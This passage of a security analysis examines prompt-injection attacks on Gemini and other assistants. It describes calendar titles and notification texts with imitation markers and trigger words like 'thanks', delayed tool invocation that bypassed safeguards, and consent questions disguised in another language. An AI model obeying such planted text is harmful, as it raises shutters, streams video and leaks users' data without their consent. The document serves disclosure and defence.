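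These rules would contain an injection that stayed inside the calendar agent, but other people write much of what that agent reports. To list a user's meetings, it has to include their titles, and whoever sends an invitation chooses its title. The researchers put their instructions in a title, so the calendar agent passed them to the orchestrator as part of a correct answer to the user's question. The attack broke neither rule, because the calendar agent shared only its output and the orchestrator itself later started the home agent.

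### From an event title to a raised shutter

Suppose Ana uses Gemini on her phone and has connected it to the shutters in her living room. An attacker sends her an invitation for Thursday, and her calendar adds it automatically.

The invitation's title is much longer than normal. It begins with text that imitates the markers Google's software might use to close a list of events and open a set of instructions. It then instructs Gemini to take on a new role as a home assistant, wait, and have Google Home open the window if the user later types one of several polite words, such as "thanks" or "great".

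On Monday Ana asks Gemini about her meetings this week. The calendar agent fetches them, and its output, including the planted title, enters the orchestrator's context. Gemini lists the meetings but doesn't operate any devices yet. Ana then types "thanks". The planted title contains an instruction to act when that word appears, so the orchestrator starts the home agent, which raises the shutters.

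The imitation markers probably helped. Ye and colleagues found that other models can treat text that sounds like a user's request as a real one. A title that appears to end the calendar data makes the text after it look less like data.

The planted title stays in Gemini's context only until the conversation ends. If Ana closed the chat on Monday and thanked Gemini for something else in a new one, the shutters would stay down. But the invitation would still be in her calendar, and another question about the week's events could load the title into the context again. Brodt and colleagues count this as persistence, but note that Gemini isn't guaranteed to retrieve the event.

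### Why the attack waited for "thanks"

The delay was necessary because Google had another safeguard, which Johann Rehberger had discovered and bypassed well before the window attack. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes the tests he began in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. He found that a malicious image could make Gemini call its tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the Workspace tool, which reads the user's mail and documents. Google had evidently decided that Gemini should not use its more sensitive tools in a turn in which it read untrusted text.

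Rehberger then wrote an email telling Gemini to wait for the user's next request, then search the user's Drive for a document about cats and print it in full. Gemini retrieved the email when he asked for it, but fetched and printed the document only after he made another request.

This technique is delayed invocation. It works because the safeguard and the model take different amounts of text into account. Call the context after the first turn C₁. It contains the planted instruction. In the second turn, the model receives

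C₂ = C₁ + the user's new message.

Google's safeguard depended on whether the current turn had brought in untrusted text. The second turn brought in none, because it added only a message from the user. But the model was using the whole context, C₂, which still contained the planted instruction.

The cat document had little effect because it appeared only on the user's own screen. Google had already blocked the image method that Gemini might have used to send it elsewhere. Rehberger reported the technique anyway, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. He warned that the impact would be high if someone found a new way to get data out or if Google added tools that could write as well as read. The tools in the 2025 attacks could do more than read and write data, and one of them controlled a boiler.

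Rehberger used delayed invocation again in an attack that he reported to Google in December 2024 and published the following February. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a user asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein. The summary ended with a planted condition and an offer to tell the user more. If the user replied "yes", "sure" or "no", Gemini saved false facts in its long-term memory, including that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. Rehberger attributes this to Gemini treating the trigger word as the user's own direct request for the action. He compares the method to phishing because the attacker has to keep the user talking, though he thought that would probably not be hard.

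Nassi and colleagues needed the technique for the same reason. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a follow-up to the invitation study, explains that Google's safeguards stopped an injection from immediately starting an unrelated agent, and credits Rehberger with the way around them. The three researchers' contribution was to apply his technique to the orchestrator, so that text from one agent could lead another to act, and to show how much an attacker could do with that.

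Brodt and colleagues describe delayed invocation as a way to bypass a more general design called plan-then-execute, in which the planner settles every step of a task before the system reads any outside text, so the text cannot add a step. But each new user message in a conversation starts another plan. By then the outside text from the previous task is already in the context, where it can influence the new plan.

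"Thanks" suits an attacker because people say it out of habit, without requesting anything. Users are even more likely to reply to a voice assistant. SafeBreach points out that when Gemini asks a question aloud, it opens the microphone and waits for an answer.

### The boiler, the lights and the missing appointment

The boiler attack followed the same steps but ended with a different command. The home agent's tool accepted the kind of ordinary phrase people say to a smart speaker, so the attacker did not need to know who made the boiler or how it connected to the network. But the phrase had to match a device in the house. A stranger could guess that a home has lights, but would be less likely to guess that it has a connected boiler and that its owner calls it "boiler".

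Wired reported that Gemini rolled up motorised shutters, which the study describes as opening the windows. With the shutters up, an intruder could see into the room and would face one less barrier, but the windows behind them might still be closed.

The lights are less well documented. Nassi and colleagues seem to have copied the wrong text, because the instruction they published for the lights is for Google Home to open the window. They also describe the lights as turning on in one passage and off in another. Wired's description of the lights going out suggests the demonstration was real, and since the boiler and shutters responded, there is little reason to doubt that the lights would too.

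Deleting an appointment was simpler because it did not involve a second agent. The calendar agent can remove events as well as read them, so an injection that arrives through the calendar can use that agent's own tools. On Gemini's website, the researchers asked for the week's events, and Gemini then deleted one at random. Almost any reply would have triggered the deletion, since the trigger was an English word of more than two letters. The planted title included an instruction not to delete the invitation itself, so the injection stayed in the calendar and could be used again. The researchers also made Gemini add events the user had not requested.

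Two other attacks used no tools and only changed Gemini's answers. In one, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis and then a stream of abuse, including a wish that the user would die. In the other, Gemini responded to the user's thanks by recommending that they invest in a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and gave a link.

### From Gemini to other apps on an Android phone

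Phones normally keep apps apart, so a malicious game, for example, cannot use the camera through a video-calling app. Gemini's utilities agent can cross this boundary because it is designed to open other apps. On Android, Google Assistant also runs with operating system permissions that ordinary apps lack. Brodt and colleagues distinguish attacks that move between agents inside one assistant, as the shutter attack did, from attacks that move between applications on the same device. The second kind lets an attacker use permissions that the user granted to another app.

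In the Zoom attack, for example, the planted title contained the web address of a Zoom meeting that the researchers had set up, with an instruction to open it when the user said thanks. When Gemini opened the address, the phone launched the Zoom app and began sending video of the user to the meeting. Gemini did not need access to the camera because the user had already given it to Zoom. In the version that Wired describes, Gemini asked whether it could do anything else, and the call started when the user said "no".

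The researchers got the same result with an instruction in the subject line of an email. In either case, a person looking at the phone would presumably have seen Zoom open. The attack would be harder to notice if the owner was talking to the phone from across the room.

The researchers needed only a web page to find the user's location. The planted title made Gemini open the page, which was on their server, in the phone's browser. The server recorded the phone's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, and the researchers looked up where that connection was. Such lookups often give a town or district, but can be wrong if the phone's traffic passes through a server elsewhere. They are much less exact than a phone's own positioning system, though a suspicious spouse could use one to check whether someone was in another city. Opening the page also started a file download.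 This was a step towards infecting the phone, but the researchers did not show the file running, and an attacker would still have needed to get it opened.

These attacks worked only on Android, because they relied on its permissions for launching other apps.

### Meeting titles and an email subject

The researchers could also take data by opening web pages. They used two invitations, one to prepare a web address and one to open it.

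The title of one invitation contained an instruction for Gemini to begin every answer about the calendar with a "source" link to a site that logs the requests it receives. Gemini was to add the names of that day's events to the end of the link's address. The title of the other invitation contained an instruction to open the link when the user said thanks. It also included the claim that Gemini could certainly do this because it had already opened an address in an earlier conversation with the user.

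When the user asked about the day's events, Gemini wrote the answer with the link at the top. When the user said thanks, the phone's browser opened the link and sent the titles of six meetings to the logging site. The researchers had made up the titles, such as "critical meeting" and "secret meeting", for the test.

This attack used the familiar method of hiding data in an address, but a separate browser app sent the request. A content security policy on Gemini's own page, like the one EchoLeak had to bypass, would therefore not have applied.

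The researchers used a single email to steal from the mailbox. Its subject line made Gemini list recent emails, build a web address containing the subject of a message from a particular sender, and open that address when the user next said "thanks". Nassi and colleagues list the result as exfiltrating a user's emails, but only the subject of one message left the phone. A subject can be revealing, and an attacker could have asked for more of them. Unlike the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT, which had extracted private text, the demonstration did not extract the body of an email.

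### Eleven demonstrations and three arguments

The researchers claim 14 attack scenarios in the study and 15 in the abstract of their second talk, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (DEF CON, 2025). They may have counted adding and deleting events separately in the abstract. They ran 11 of the 14 scenarios in the study.

| Scenario | What acted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech | Gemini's answer | Demonstrated |
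| Spam | Gemini's answer | Demonstrated |
| Phishing | Gemini's answer | Argued from the spam attack |
| False information in memory | Memory tool | Rehberger's earlier demonstration |
| Deleting or adding events | Calendar agent | Demonstrated |
| Opening windows (shutters) | Home agent | Demonstrated |
| Switching on the boiler | Home agent | Demonstrated |
| Switching lights | Home agent | Demonstrated |
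| Starting a download | Browser | Demonstrated |
| Finding the user's location | Browser | Demonstrated |
| Streaming video | Zoom | Demonstrated |
| Leaking meeting titles | Browser | Demonstrated |
| Leaking an email's subject | Browser | Demonstrated |
| Email worm | Browser and attacker's server | Argued from the email leak |

An attacker could easily move from spam to phishing. Gemini had already shown the user a link chosen by the attacker, and a link to a fake login page would have looked much the same. It would take an experiment with real users to find out whether people would enter their passwords, but the researchers argue that people trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a text message. PromptArmor's phishing attack on Slack AI depended on similar trust.

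The DEF CON abstract includes launching a worm among the things the researchers "show", but for Gemini they had only explained how one might work. The hijacked assistant would send the user's email contacts to the attacker's server, which would then mail the same injection to each of them. The demonstration had leaked a subject line, whereas a worm would need many email addresses and new victims who happened to ask Gemini about their mail and then reply. The method doesn't rule this out, and later in 2025 Radware's ZombieAgent made ChatGPT leak email addresses so that the attacker's server could write to them.

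The study relies entirely on Rehberger for its account of false memories. SafeBreach says in its follow-up that delayed invocation triggered tools in the invitation study but did not make Gemini save anything to its long-term memory or schedule a recurring action. The firm suspected that those features had a stricter check. Rehberger had succeeded with a similar technique only months earlier, so Google may have tightened the check in between, or his wording may have been better suited to passing it.

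Google, by contrast, understates the findings when it describes the study as demonstrating "theoretical scenarios". That description fits the worm, but the Zoom call and boiler attacks ran on the product that Google's customers were using.

### What the attacker needed

The attacker had to know the victim's email address, which is often easy to find, and the victim had to use Gemini with the relevant account or device connected. The planted event also had to get into the calendar, which depended on a setting. Google and the researchers disagree about what that setting usually is.

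Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three settings for adding invitations to a user's calendar: add all of them automatically, add only those from known senders, or add only those the user has responded to. The known-sender option dates from 2022. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) defines known senders as people at the same company, in the user's contacts or with whom the user has interacted before.

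Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings on who can add calendar invitations. The researchers replied that they had demonstrated some of the attacks with an email subject or a document title instead. This only partly answers Wen's objection, because the published email attacks were the Zoom call and the leaked subject line. The instructions for the shutters and the boiler were both in calendar invitations, so his objection applies most to the attacks on household devices.

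It is hard to establish how many people had each setting. In February 2023, 9to5Google (2023) explained how to go back to accepting invitations from everyone, which suggests that some users already had the stricter setting without choosing it. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page updated in September 2026, describes the stricter setting as the default. But defaults can differ between organisations. According to Mount Holyoke College's *Manage Google Calendar to block spam*, the college made "Only if the sender is known" its default on 1 December 2025, months after the researchers' talk. Wen was probably right that many accounts would have kept a stranger's invitation out of the calendar, but other accounts would have let it in.

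The stricter setting also leaves several routes for an attack. Calendar would still accept invitations from people the victim knows, and some of them, such as a former partner, a colleague or a boss, are among those with the most reason to track the victim's location or look into their home. A stranger could become a known sender by first getting the victim to reply to a harmless message, since Calendar automatically adds later invitations from anyone the user has interacted with, according to 9to5Google. An invitation that Calendar keeps out still reaches the user as an email. Gemini reads email subjects too, so a malicious title might have worked from the inbox, though the researchers did not report trying this.

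Changing the setting does not clear out invitations that have already arrived. Google notes that the new choice applies only to new ones.

Once the event was in the calendar, the user had to ask Gemini about a period that included it, then say something else in the same conversation. The researchers call this a half-click attack. They accept that it requires user action, but point out that people already check their meetings several times a day. By the field's usual standard the attack was zero-click, though it needed one more turn than EchoLeak.

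That extra turn gave the user a chance to notice a title full of instructions, which looks odd in a list of meetings. An attacker could reduce the risk of being noticed by sending several invitations. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports that, according to SafeBreach, only five events appear on the screen at first. A sixth stays hidden until the user selects "Show more", but Gemini still reads it.

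### How easy the attacks were, and how often they worked

Nassi and colleagues conducted the study partly to change the minds of security professionals who considered attacks on AI systems impractical. They blame this view on a decade of research into image classifiers, in which attackers altered pictures imperceptibly to cause mistakes. Those attacks usually required full access to the model, expensive hardware and expertise in machine learning, none of which an attacker needs to send an invitation with a paragraph in its title. Cohen told Wired that the team had developed all its techniques in plain English, and the researchers maintain that almost anyone could write such a prompt.

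This somewhat understates the work involved. Several of the published instructions include the internal names of Gemini's functions for controlling the home or opening an address, which an attacker would first have had to discover. Radware had to do the same with Deep Research before its attack on ChatGPT succeeded. The imitation markers also suggest some experimenting with how Gemini receives calendar data. Rehberger, who praised the study for showing the physical consequences, told Wired that such attacks may take a hacker some effort. Most of that effort goes into getting an injection to work once, after which the attacker can send the same invitation to any number of people.

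How often the attack would work is unknown. The researchers published videos and screenshots of successful attacks but no success rates, and they did not report how many wordings they tried before one worked. A single success can harm a user, for example by subjecting them to a stream of abuse or turning on the boiler. The success rate matters more to an attacker choosing a target, because a burglar could not rely on an attack that opens a shutter only one time in fifty.

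The researchers ran all the tests on their own accounts and devices, and Wen told Wired that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws. Google could check this more easily than outsiders could, as Microsoft could with Copilot, but it would still have had to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones, and a request to the home agent to raise the shutters looks the same whether it originated with the person in the room or with a calendar title.

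## How dangerous the Gemini attacks were judged to be, and what Google changed

Nassi and colleagues had no victims or success rates to measure, so they scored each attack on how much harm it could do and how little an attacker would need to carry it out. In the study behind their DEF CON talk, they rated ten of the 14 scenarios high risk or worse. They also estimated that suitable safeguards would reduce every scenario to medium risk or lower. Google deployed its own safeguards in 2025, and researchers have since bypassed them at least twice.

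### A scoring method from car security

The researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyberattacks on cars. They scored each scenario for impact and likelihood, then looked up the risk in a matrix that combines the two.

Impact covers financial, operational, safety and privacy harm to the user. Each is rated on five levels, from negligible to critical, and the highest of the four ratings becomes the impact score. An attack that films users at home therefore counts as critical even if they lose no money. For safety, the researchers reserved the critical level for threats to life, such as someone hijacking a moving car.

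Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy):

L = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6.

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", 1.8 or more as "likely", 1.2 or more as "moderately likely", 0.6 or more as "unlikely", and anything lower as "very unlikely". For an attack with critical impact, these ratings correspond to critical, very high, high, medium and low risk, respectively.

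The table shows the scores for raising the shutters ("opening the windows" in the study). The last two columns give the researchers' estimate for an assistant with their proposed safeguards.

| Factor | What the attacker needs | Score | With proposed safeguards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 | A cluster of graphics processors | 1 |
| Expertise | A computing degree or similar skill | 2 | PhD-level skill in AI | 1 |
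| Opportunity | Any time | 3 | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 | How the safeguards work inside | 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 | Several months | 0 |
| User's part | A common request | 2 | A common request | 2 |
| **Average** | | **2.5** | | **1.17** |

An average of 2.5 is "very likely", and the researchers rated the impact as critical, so the risk is critical.

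The researchers rated the impact critical solely because of the loss of privacy if someone photographed the user through the open window. They rated the danger of a burglar climbing in one level lower, as severe. The critical rating seems too high. Their own examples of a critical loss of privacy are stolen emails or passwords and live recording, whereas an open shutter exposes the user only if someone is outside with a camera. A severe impact rating would have lowered the risk from critical to very high.

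The other half of the result, "very likely", is misleading. The study also calls this score "practicality", which fits better because its six factors measure how little the attacker needs. They don't measure how often the attack works, how many people own motorised shutters, or how many burglars would think of trying it. An attack can therefore be scored as very likely even if such attacks are "exceedingly rare", which is how Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injections in the same week that the researchers presented their findings.

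Averaging can also hide a serious obstacle. An attack that needed equipment only a government owns would score 0 for equipment but would still average 2.5 if everything else were easy.

The shutter rating does not depend much on any one factor, though. The preparation score is the easiest to dispute, since preparing in less than a day is realistic only for someone who already has a working injection. If finding the wording took a few weeks, that score would drop from 3 to 1 and the average to about 2.17, but the risk would still be very high.

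### Seventy-three per cent

The researchers' ratings for all 14 scenarios were as follows.

| Scenarios | Risk | Risk with proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video, opening windows, leaking emails, email worm | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meetings, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, boiler, lights, finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting or adding events, starting a download | Medium | Very low |
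| False information in memory | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues state that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but in their list 10 of 14 do, or 71%. The 73% could come from counting both entries for streaming video in their scoring table, which would make it 11 of 15, or from counting only the 11 scenarios they demonstrated, eight of which rated high or worse. The discrepancy does not affect the argument.

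The percentage depends on how the researchers divided up the scenarios. If they had treated the boiler and the lights as one attack on household devices, it would have been 69%. They also scored each attack by what it could lead to, which was sometimes more than they had shown. They rated the email leak as critical although their demonstration extracted one subject line, and the worm as critical although they never built one for Gemini.

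### The assumption behind "medium"

The researchers based the lower ratings on five safeguards:

- Each agent shares only its output with the orchestrator.
- Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and the user must approve any second tool that an agent calls while handling one request.
- Fixed rules check text going in and out, for example for offensive words or for the @ sign that Gemini uses to call an agent.
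- The user must confirm operations that involve outside data.
- The system compares what it would do with and without the outside text, and asks the user if the two differ.

They assumed that with these safeguards in place, an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. Under these assumptions, the shutter attack's average likelihood score falls to 7/6 (1.17), or "unlikely", and its risk to medium.

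The average of 1.17 is only just below the cut-off of 1.2, so raising any one of the six scores by a point would bring the average to 1.33 and the risk rating to high. For example, the rating would change if an attacker needed only a computing degree, or three weeks instead of several months.

The researchers did not test the safeguards, so the scores are estimates. They gave all five classes of attack the same six scores, although the safeguards protected against some classes much more than others. All five safeguards covered attacks in which one agent's text starts another agent, but only the limit on calling several tools covered misuse of a single agent's own tools, such as deleting the appointment. Gemini already had the first safeguard and half of the second, and the calendar attack had got around both.

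It is strange, in this study, to assume that one round of safeguards would make expert knowledge and expensive hardware necessary for an attack. The attacks it had just demonstrated used meeting titles and required neither.

### Google's changes in 2025

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days, until 23 May, to develop and deploy fixes. It met the researchers by video on 6 March and described its defences in two public posts that spring and summer. On 26 June, it sent the researchers a statement to include in their study.

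Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (20 May 2025) describes changes to the model itself. Google used an automated system to attack Gemini repeatedly and find injections that worked, then trained the model to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. The post reports a significantly lower success rate for attacks but gives no figure, and states that "no model is completely immune".

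Google also added protections to the software around the model. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025) lists five layers. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in the user's emails and files and remove the affected items before Gemini answers. Reminders placed around the text direct the model to stick to the user's task. Gemini removes suspicious links from its answers and does not display images from outside addresses, so Google considered that the image route used in EchoLeak did not apply to Gemini. The user must confirm certain actions. When Google blocks an attack, it tells the user and links to an explanation.

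Confirmations most directly addressed the attacks on the shutters and the boiler. In June, Google's example of an action that needed confirmation was deleting calendar events, but it told the researchers in its statement that confirmations now also cover device control and actions that cross from one application to another. If Ana thanked Gemini for listing her meetings, it should now ask before raising the shutters, so she could refuse. The link checks addressed the attacks that opened a web page to find the user's location or steal meeting titles.

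Google was already working on some of these layers before the study, and says it responded by speeding up that work. Nassi and colleagues note that the five layers were either not yet deployed or ineffective when they ran their tests. Google was still rolling out the classifiers in mid-June. It also reran the researchers' original prompts, with many variations, and reported that the defences held, but published no success rates from those tests.

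The researchers had suggested two further measures for when prevention fails. Gemini would tell the user about every operation it had carried out and offer a button to reverse it. Google's notices, as described in June, report attacks that it has stopped, so they would not help a user after an attack had turned on their boiler.

### A "yes" to a question the user did not understand

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, tested the new defences and reported his results to Google on 17 August 2025, the same month as the team's talks. SafeBreach published the results in June 2026. His work is the most detailed public test of Gemini's home controls since the original study.

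Yair used message notifications instead of calendar invitations. On Android, Gemini can read out notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, text messages and other apps, so anyone who can send the victim a message can put text into Gemini's context.

Google's fix blocked the original technique. When Yair planted an instruction to open the window once the user said "yes" or "thanks", Gemini refused every time. But if the planted text made Gemini first ask whether the user wanted the window open, and the user said "yes", the window opened. Google has not published how its check works, but Yair inferred from trial and error that it compares the user's reply with Gemini's last message to determine whether the reply makes sense as permission.

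Yair therefore needed Gemini to ask for permission without the user realising it, and he found two ways to do this. In the first, Gemini asked the real question in a language the user did not speak, such as Chinese, and then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. A user who took the Chinese for a glitch would answer the English question, and the check would count the answer as consent to open the window. In the second, Gemini showed the real question on the screen inside a type of link that the voice assistant did not read aloud. Meanwhile, it said there had been an error and asked whether the user was still there. A driver would probably say "yes" without looking at the screen. Yair also combined the two methods.

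With this technique he regained control of connected windows, a boiler and lights. He also made Gemini store a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a task to read out recent messages every evening at eight. Neither was achieved in the original study. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a false entry planted through a phone would also affect Gemini on the user's other devices.

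The link checks had also improved. Gemini refused to open addresses that Google's Safe Browsing database did not recognise as safe, and apparently also refused recognised addresses if extra data had been added to the end. That would block the method that had leaked the meeting titles. But Gemini followed redirects, so an approved site could send the phone on to a Zoom meeting and start the camera. For the demonstration, Yair set up the test phone so that SafeBreach's own domain led to a server he controlled; the real website never redirected anyone. A real attacker would have needed a domain that had served harmless pages for long enough to be approved.

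One attack did not involve tools, so no confirmation could have stopped it. Yair made Gemini announce an invented message and attribute it to a real contact, whose name Gemini took from the other notifications. He did not need to know the victim's contacts, so an attacker could have sent the same text to many people.

The confirmation failed because it took place in the conversation, where the attacker could influence what Gemini said. A prompt displayed by the phone's software, with fixed wording in the user's language, would have been much harder to fake. But it would have required drivers to look at the screen, which a voice assistant is supposed to help them avoid.

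Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped these attacks. SafeBreach does not report retesting them. The classifier helps by catching the planted text before Gemini acts on it, but neither company has announced a change to how Gemini interprets a "yes". The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone has used the technique on real victims, and says users can prevent the attack by stopping Gemini from reading their notifications.

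### A plainly worded invitation

On 19 January 2026, the security firm Miggo reported that a calendar invitation could again make Gemini leak data from private meetings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

Miggo put its instructions in the description of an event and sent the victim an invitation. When the victim asked Gemini a question such as whether they were free on Saturday, Gemini read this event along with the others. It then summarised the victim's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It told the victim only that the time was free. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo as saying that in many companies'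 calendar set-ups, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

The attack avoided most of what Google had added the year before:

- The wording gave the classifiers little to detect. The 2025 invitations had contained imitation markers and the names of internal functions, but Miggo's text could have passed for a request from the user. People do ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings and put the result in their calendar.
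- The data never left through a web address, so there was no link to check. The calendar carried it to the attacker.
- Gemini created the event without the victim noticing. Google's published example of an action that needs confirmation was deleting events. Adding one seems harmless by comparison, because it destroys nothing and the user can easily remove it.

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Miggo concluded that filters for suspicious patterns are inadequate against such attacks. Miggo sells application security, but the example supports its conclusion, because the harm came from combining two ordinary calendar functions with an event that a stranger could read, and the wording did not have to reveal that.

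The attack exposed meetings but not mail or files, and it worked only if the calendar was set up so that the attacker could see the new event.

Yair worked by trial and error from outside, and Miggo used ordinary language, so neither attack fits the assumption that beating a safeguarded assistant takes a cluster of graphics processors and inside knowledge. Suppose, in the study's favor, that both still required PhD-level expertise and months of preparation. With a laptop, the victim's contact details and a common request from the user, the six scores would be 3, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 2, for an average of 1.83, or "likely". On the researchers' matrix, that makes opening the windows a very high risk and leaking meetings a high one, while the study had predicted medium for both.

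This is weaker evidence against the five proposed safeguards than against the assumption, because Google's safeguards were different. The study proposed that the user must approve a second tool from the same agent. That rule would have interrupted Miggo's attack, since the calendar agent first read events and then created one. The researchers also suggested barring Gemini from starting any other agent after it has read outside data. If that ban lasted into the next turn of the conversation, Yair's "yes" would not have opened a window, but Gemini also could not have controlled the lights for Ana right after she asked about her meetings.

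### Further fixes and front doors

Gemini products had other leaks besides the one Miggo reported. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records a zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise, the version for companies, that could expose Gmail, Calendar and Docs data. Google fixed it before it caused any known harm. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how Gemini's browsing tool could send private data to an attacker's server without displaying a link or an image, so checks on what the user sees would have missed the leak.

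By April 2026 Google had organised its defences to handle a steady stream of such findings. Gavish describes a central policy engine that controls confirmations, how web addresses are handled and which tools Gemini may use one after another. Google can change these rules through configuration faster than it can retrain a model, and can block a newly reported attack by its text pattern while it works on a broader fix. It then generates variations of each attack to retrain its classifiers and the model. It also runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without a defence to measure its effect. Those measurements would show much of what could only be estimated in the 2025 scoring, but Google has published none of the figures.

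A simpler rule gave some protection in the home by limiting which devices Gemini could control. Willison (2024) quotes Google's help text from when Gemini was first gaining access to household devices. Gemini could operate lights, heating and window coverings, but could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates, garage doors and cameras. For those actions, it gave the user a link to the Google Home app. Google also warned people not to rely on Gemini where a device that failed to start or stop could injure someone. These restrictions help explain why the researchers raised shutters in Tel Aviv instead of unlocking a door, even though their list of possible attackers includes a burglar who wants a door unlocked.

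Google has since expanded what people can do in their homes by voice. *Gemini for Home*, the launch post for its newer household assistant, gives examples of one sentence that turns on most of the lights and locks the front door, and another that sets up a routine to lock the door every day at sunset. The examples only lock doors, which is less risky than unlocking them, and the post does not mention injected instructions. The older restriction protected a lock even when an injection got past every filter, but where Gemini can operate the lock, its security depends on the filters and confirmations.

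## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the ten attacks below, an outsider's text reached an assistant that had access the outsider lacked. The attacks appear in order of publication. The time to a fix is the time from the researchers' first report until the vendor blocked the attack they had demonstrated. Blocking that attack did not always remove the underlying weakness.

| Case | Who could plant the text | What the user had to do | What the assistant could reach | What it did | Could that be undone? | Report to fix | Known victims |
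|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Anyone with an account in the workspace | Ask about a stored key, click a link | The user's private channels, all public ones | Put an API key into a link | No, but the key can be replaced | 6 days | None known to Slack |
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email the user | Ask Copilot about a matching subject | Mail, files, chats | Sent data out through an image | No | About 5 months | None known to Microsoft or Aim |
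| Copilot Studio agent | Anyone who could email the agent | Nothing | Customer records, outgoing mail | Emailed records to the attacker | No | 9 weeks | None reported |
| Gemini invitation | Anyone whose invitation the calendar accepted | Ask about the week, then reply | Calendar, mail, phone apps, household devices | Raised shutters, ran a boiler, deleted an event, streamed video | Partly | 4–6 months | None known to Google |
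| ShadowLeak | Anyone who could email the user | Ask for research on the day's mail | Mailbox, web | Sent out a name and home address | No | About 7 weeks | None reported |
| ForcedLeak | Anyone, through a sales form | Ask Agentforce to handle the lead | Customer database | Sent out other leads' email addresses | No | 6 weeks | None reported |
| ZombieAgent | Anyone who could email the user | Ask ChatGPT to read mail | Mailbox, ChatGPT's memory | Leaked mail, altered memory | Memory only | Over 11 weeks | None reported |
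| SearchLeak | Anyone who could send a link | Click it | Mail, calendar, files | Sent data out through an image | No, but login codes expire | Fixed by 4 June 2026 | None reported |
| ChatMate | Anyone who could supply a document | Give it to Copilot | Files, meetings | Answered the attacker's questions | No, but passwords can be changed | About 2 months | None reported |
| ReLeak | Anyone who could email the user | Use Copilot for an ordinary task | Everything the user could open | Sent data out by image, file or code | No | 4–16 weeks | None known to Cato |

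In six cases the attacker only had to send an email or fill in a public form. The user usually triggered the attack by using the product normally, such as by asking about their mail. Only the Copilot Studio agent acted without a user doing anything.

Slack produced the quickest fix, on the same day that PromptArmor went public. In the other cases with known dates, the researchers held off publishing until the vendor had a fix, which took between four weeks and about half a year. With only one case of early publication, it's unclear whether publicity hurried Slack or its flaw was easier to fix.

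Some of the damage in the Gemini case was easy to reverse. A homeowner can lower the shutters and turn off the boiler, though that does not undo whatever happened in the meantime. A company cannot recall a leaked email, but it can make a stolen key useless by replacing it once it discovers the theft.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after Aim published EchoLeak, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can easily make it steal its user's data.

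Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had shown this kind of theft, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors had fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. He was more worried about people who connect tools from different makers themselves, because no single vendor controls the combination. A single tool can also be enough for such a theft, as with a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments written by strangers, open private projects and publish changes that anyone could see.

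All ten cases include at least one leak, and every leak fits this account. The data left through a link in one case, an outgoing email in another, and images, web requests, generated files or code in the rest. Copilot kept leaking data after Microsoft's patches because it still had all three abilities.

Johann Rehberger's early test on Gemini is close to an experiment that removes one ability. Gemini followed the instructions in the email he planted, but he got no data because the image route for extracting it was already blocked.

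The attack on the shutters in Tel Aviv does not fit Willison's trifecta. To raise them, Gemini had to read a stranger's invitation and control a device, but it did not need private data or a way to send data out. The same is true of the deleted appointment and the false medical diagnosis. Willison was describing data theft, so these cases do not refute him. But someone who used the trifecta as a general safety test would approve an assistant that read strangers' invitations and could unlock the front door, as long as it could not send data out.

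An assistant is at risk if it reads untrusted text and can do anything harmful. This rule is broader than the trifecta and would cover these cases, but nearly every useful assistant meets both conditions. The trifecta is more practical because a designer might be able to remove one of its elements.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues start from the attacker's actions. Security teams have long divided a conventional break-in into steps, called a kill chain, because defenders who interrupt one step may stop the rest. Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea to attacks on language models in January 2026, with seven stages:

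1. **Initial access:** the planted text enters the model's context.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something that its training or standing instructions forbid.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the hijacked assistant finds out what data and tools it has.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive so that they can take effect again later.
5. **Command and control:** the attacker sends new instructions to an assistant that is already hijacked.
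6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to another agent, application, user or device.
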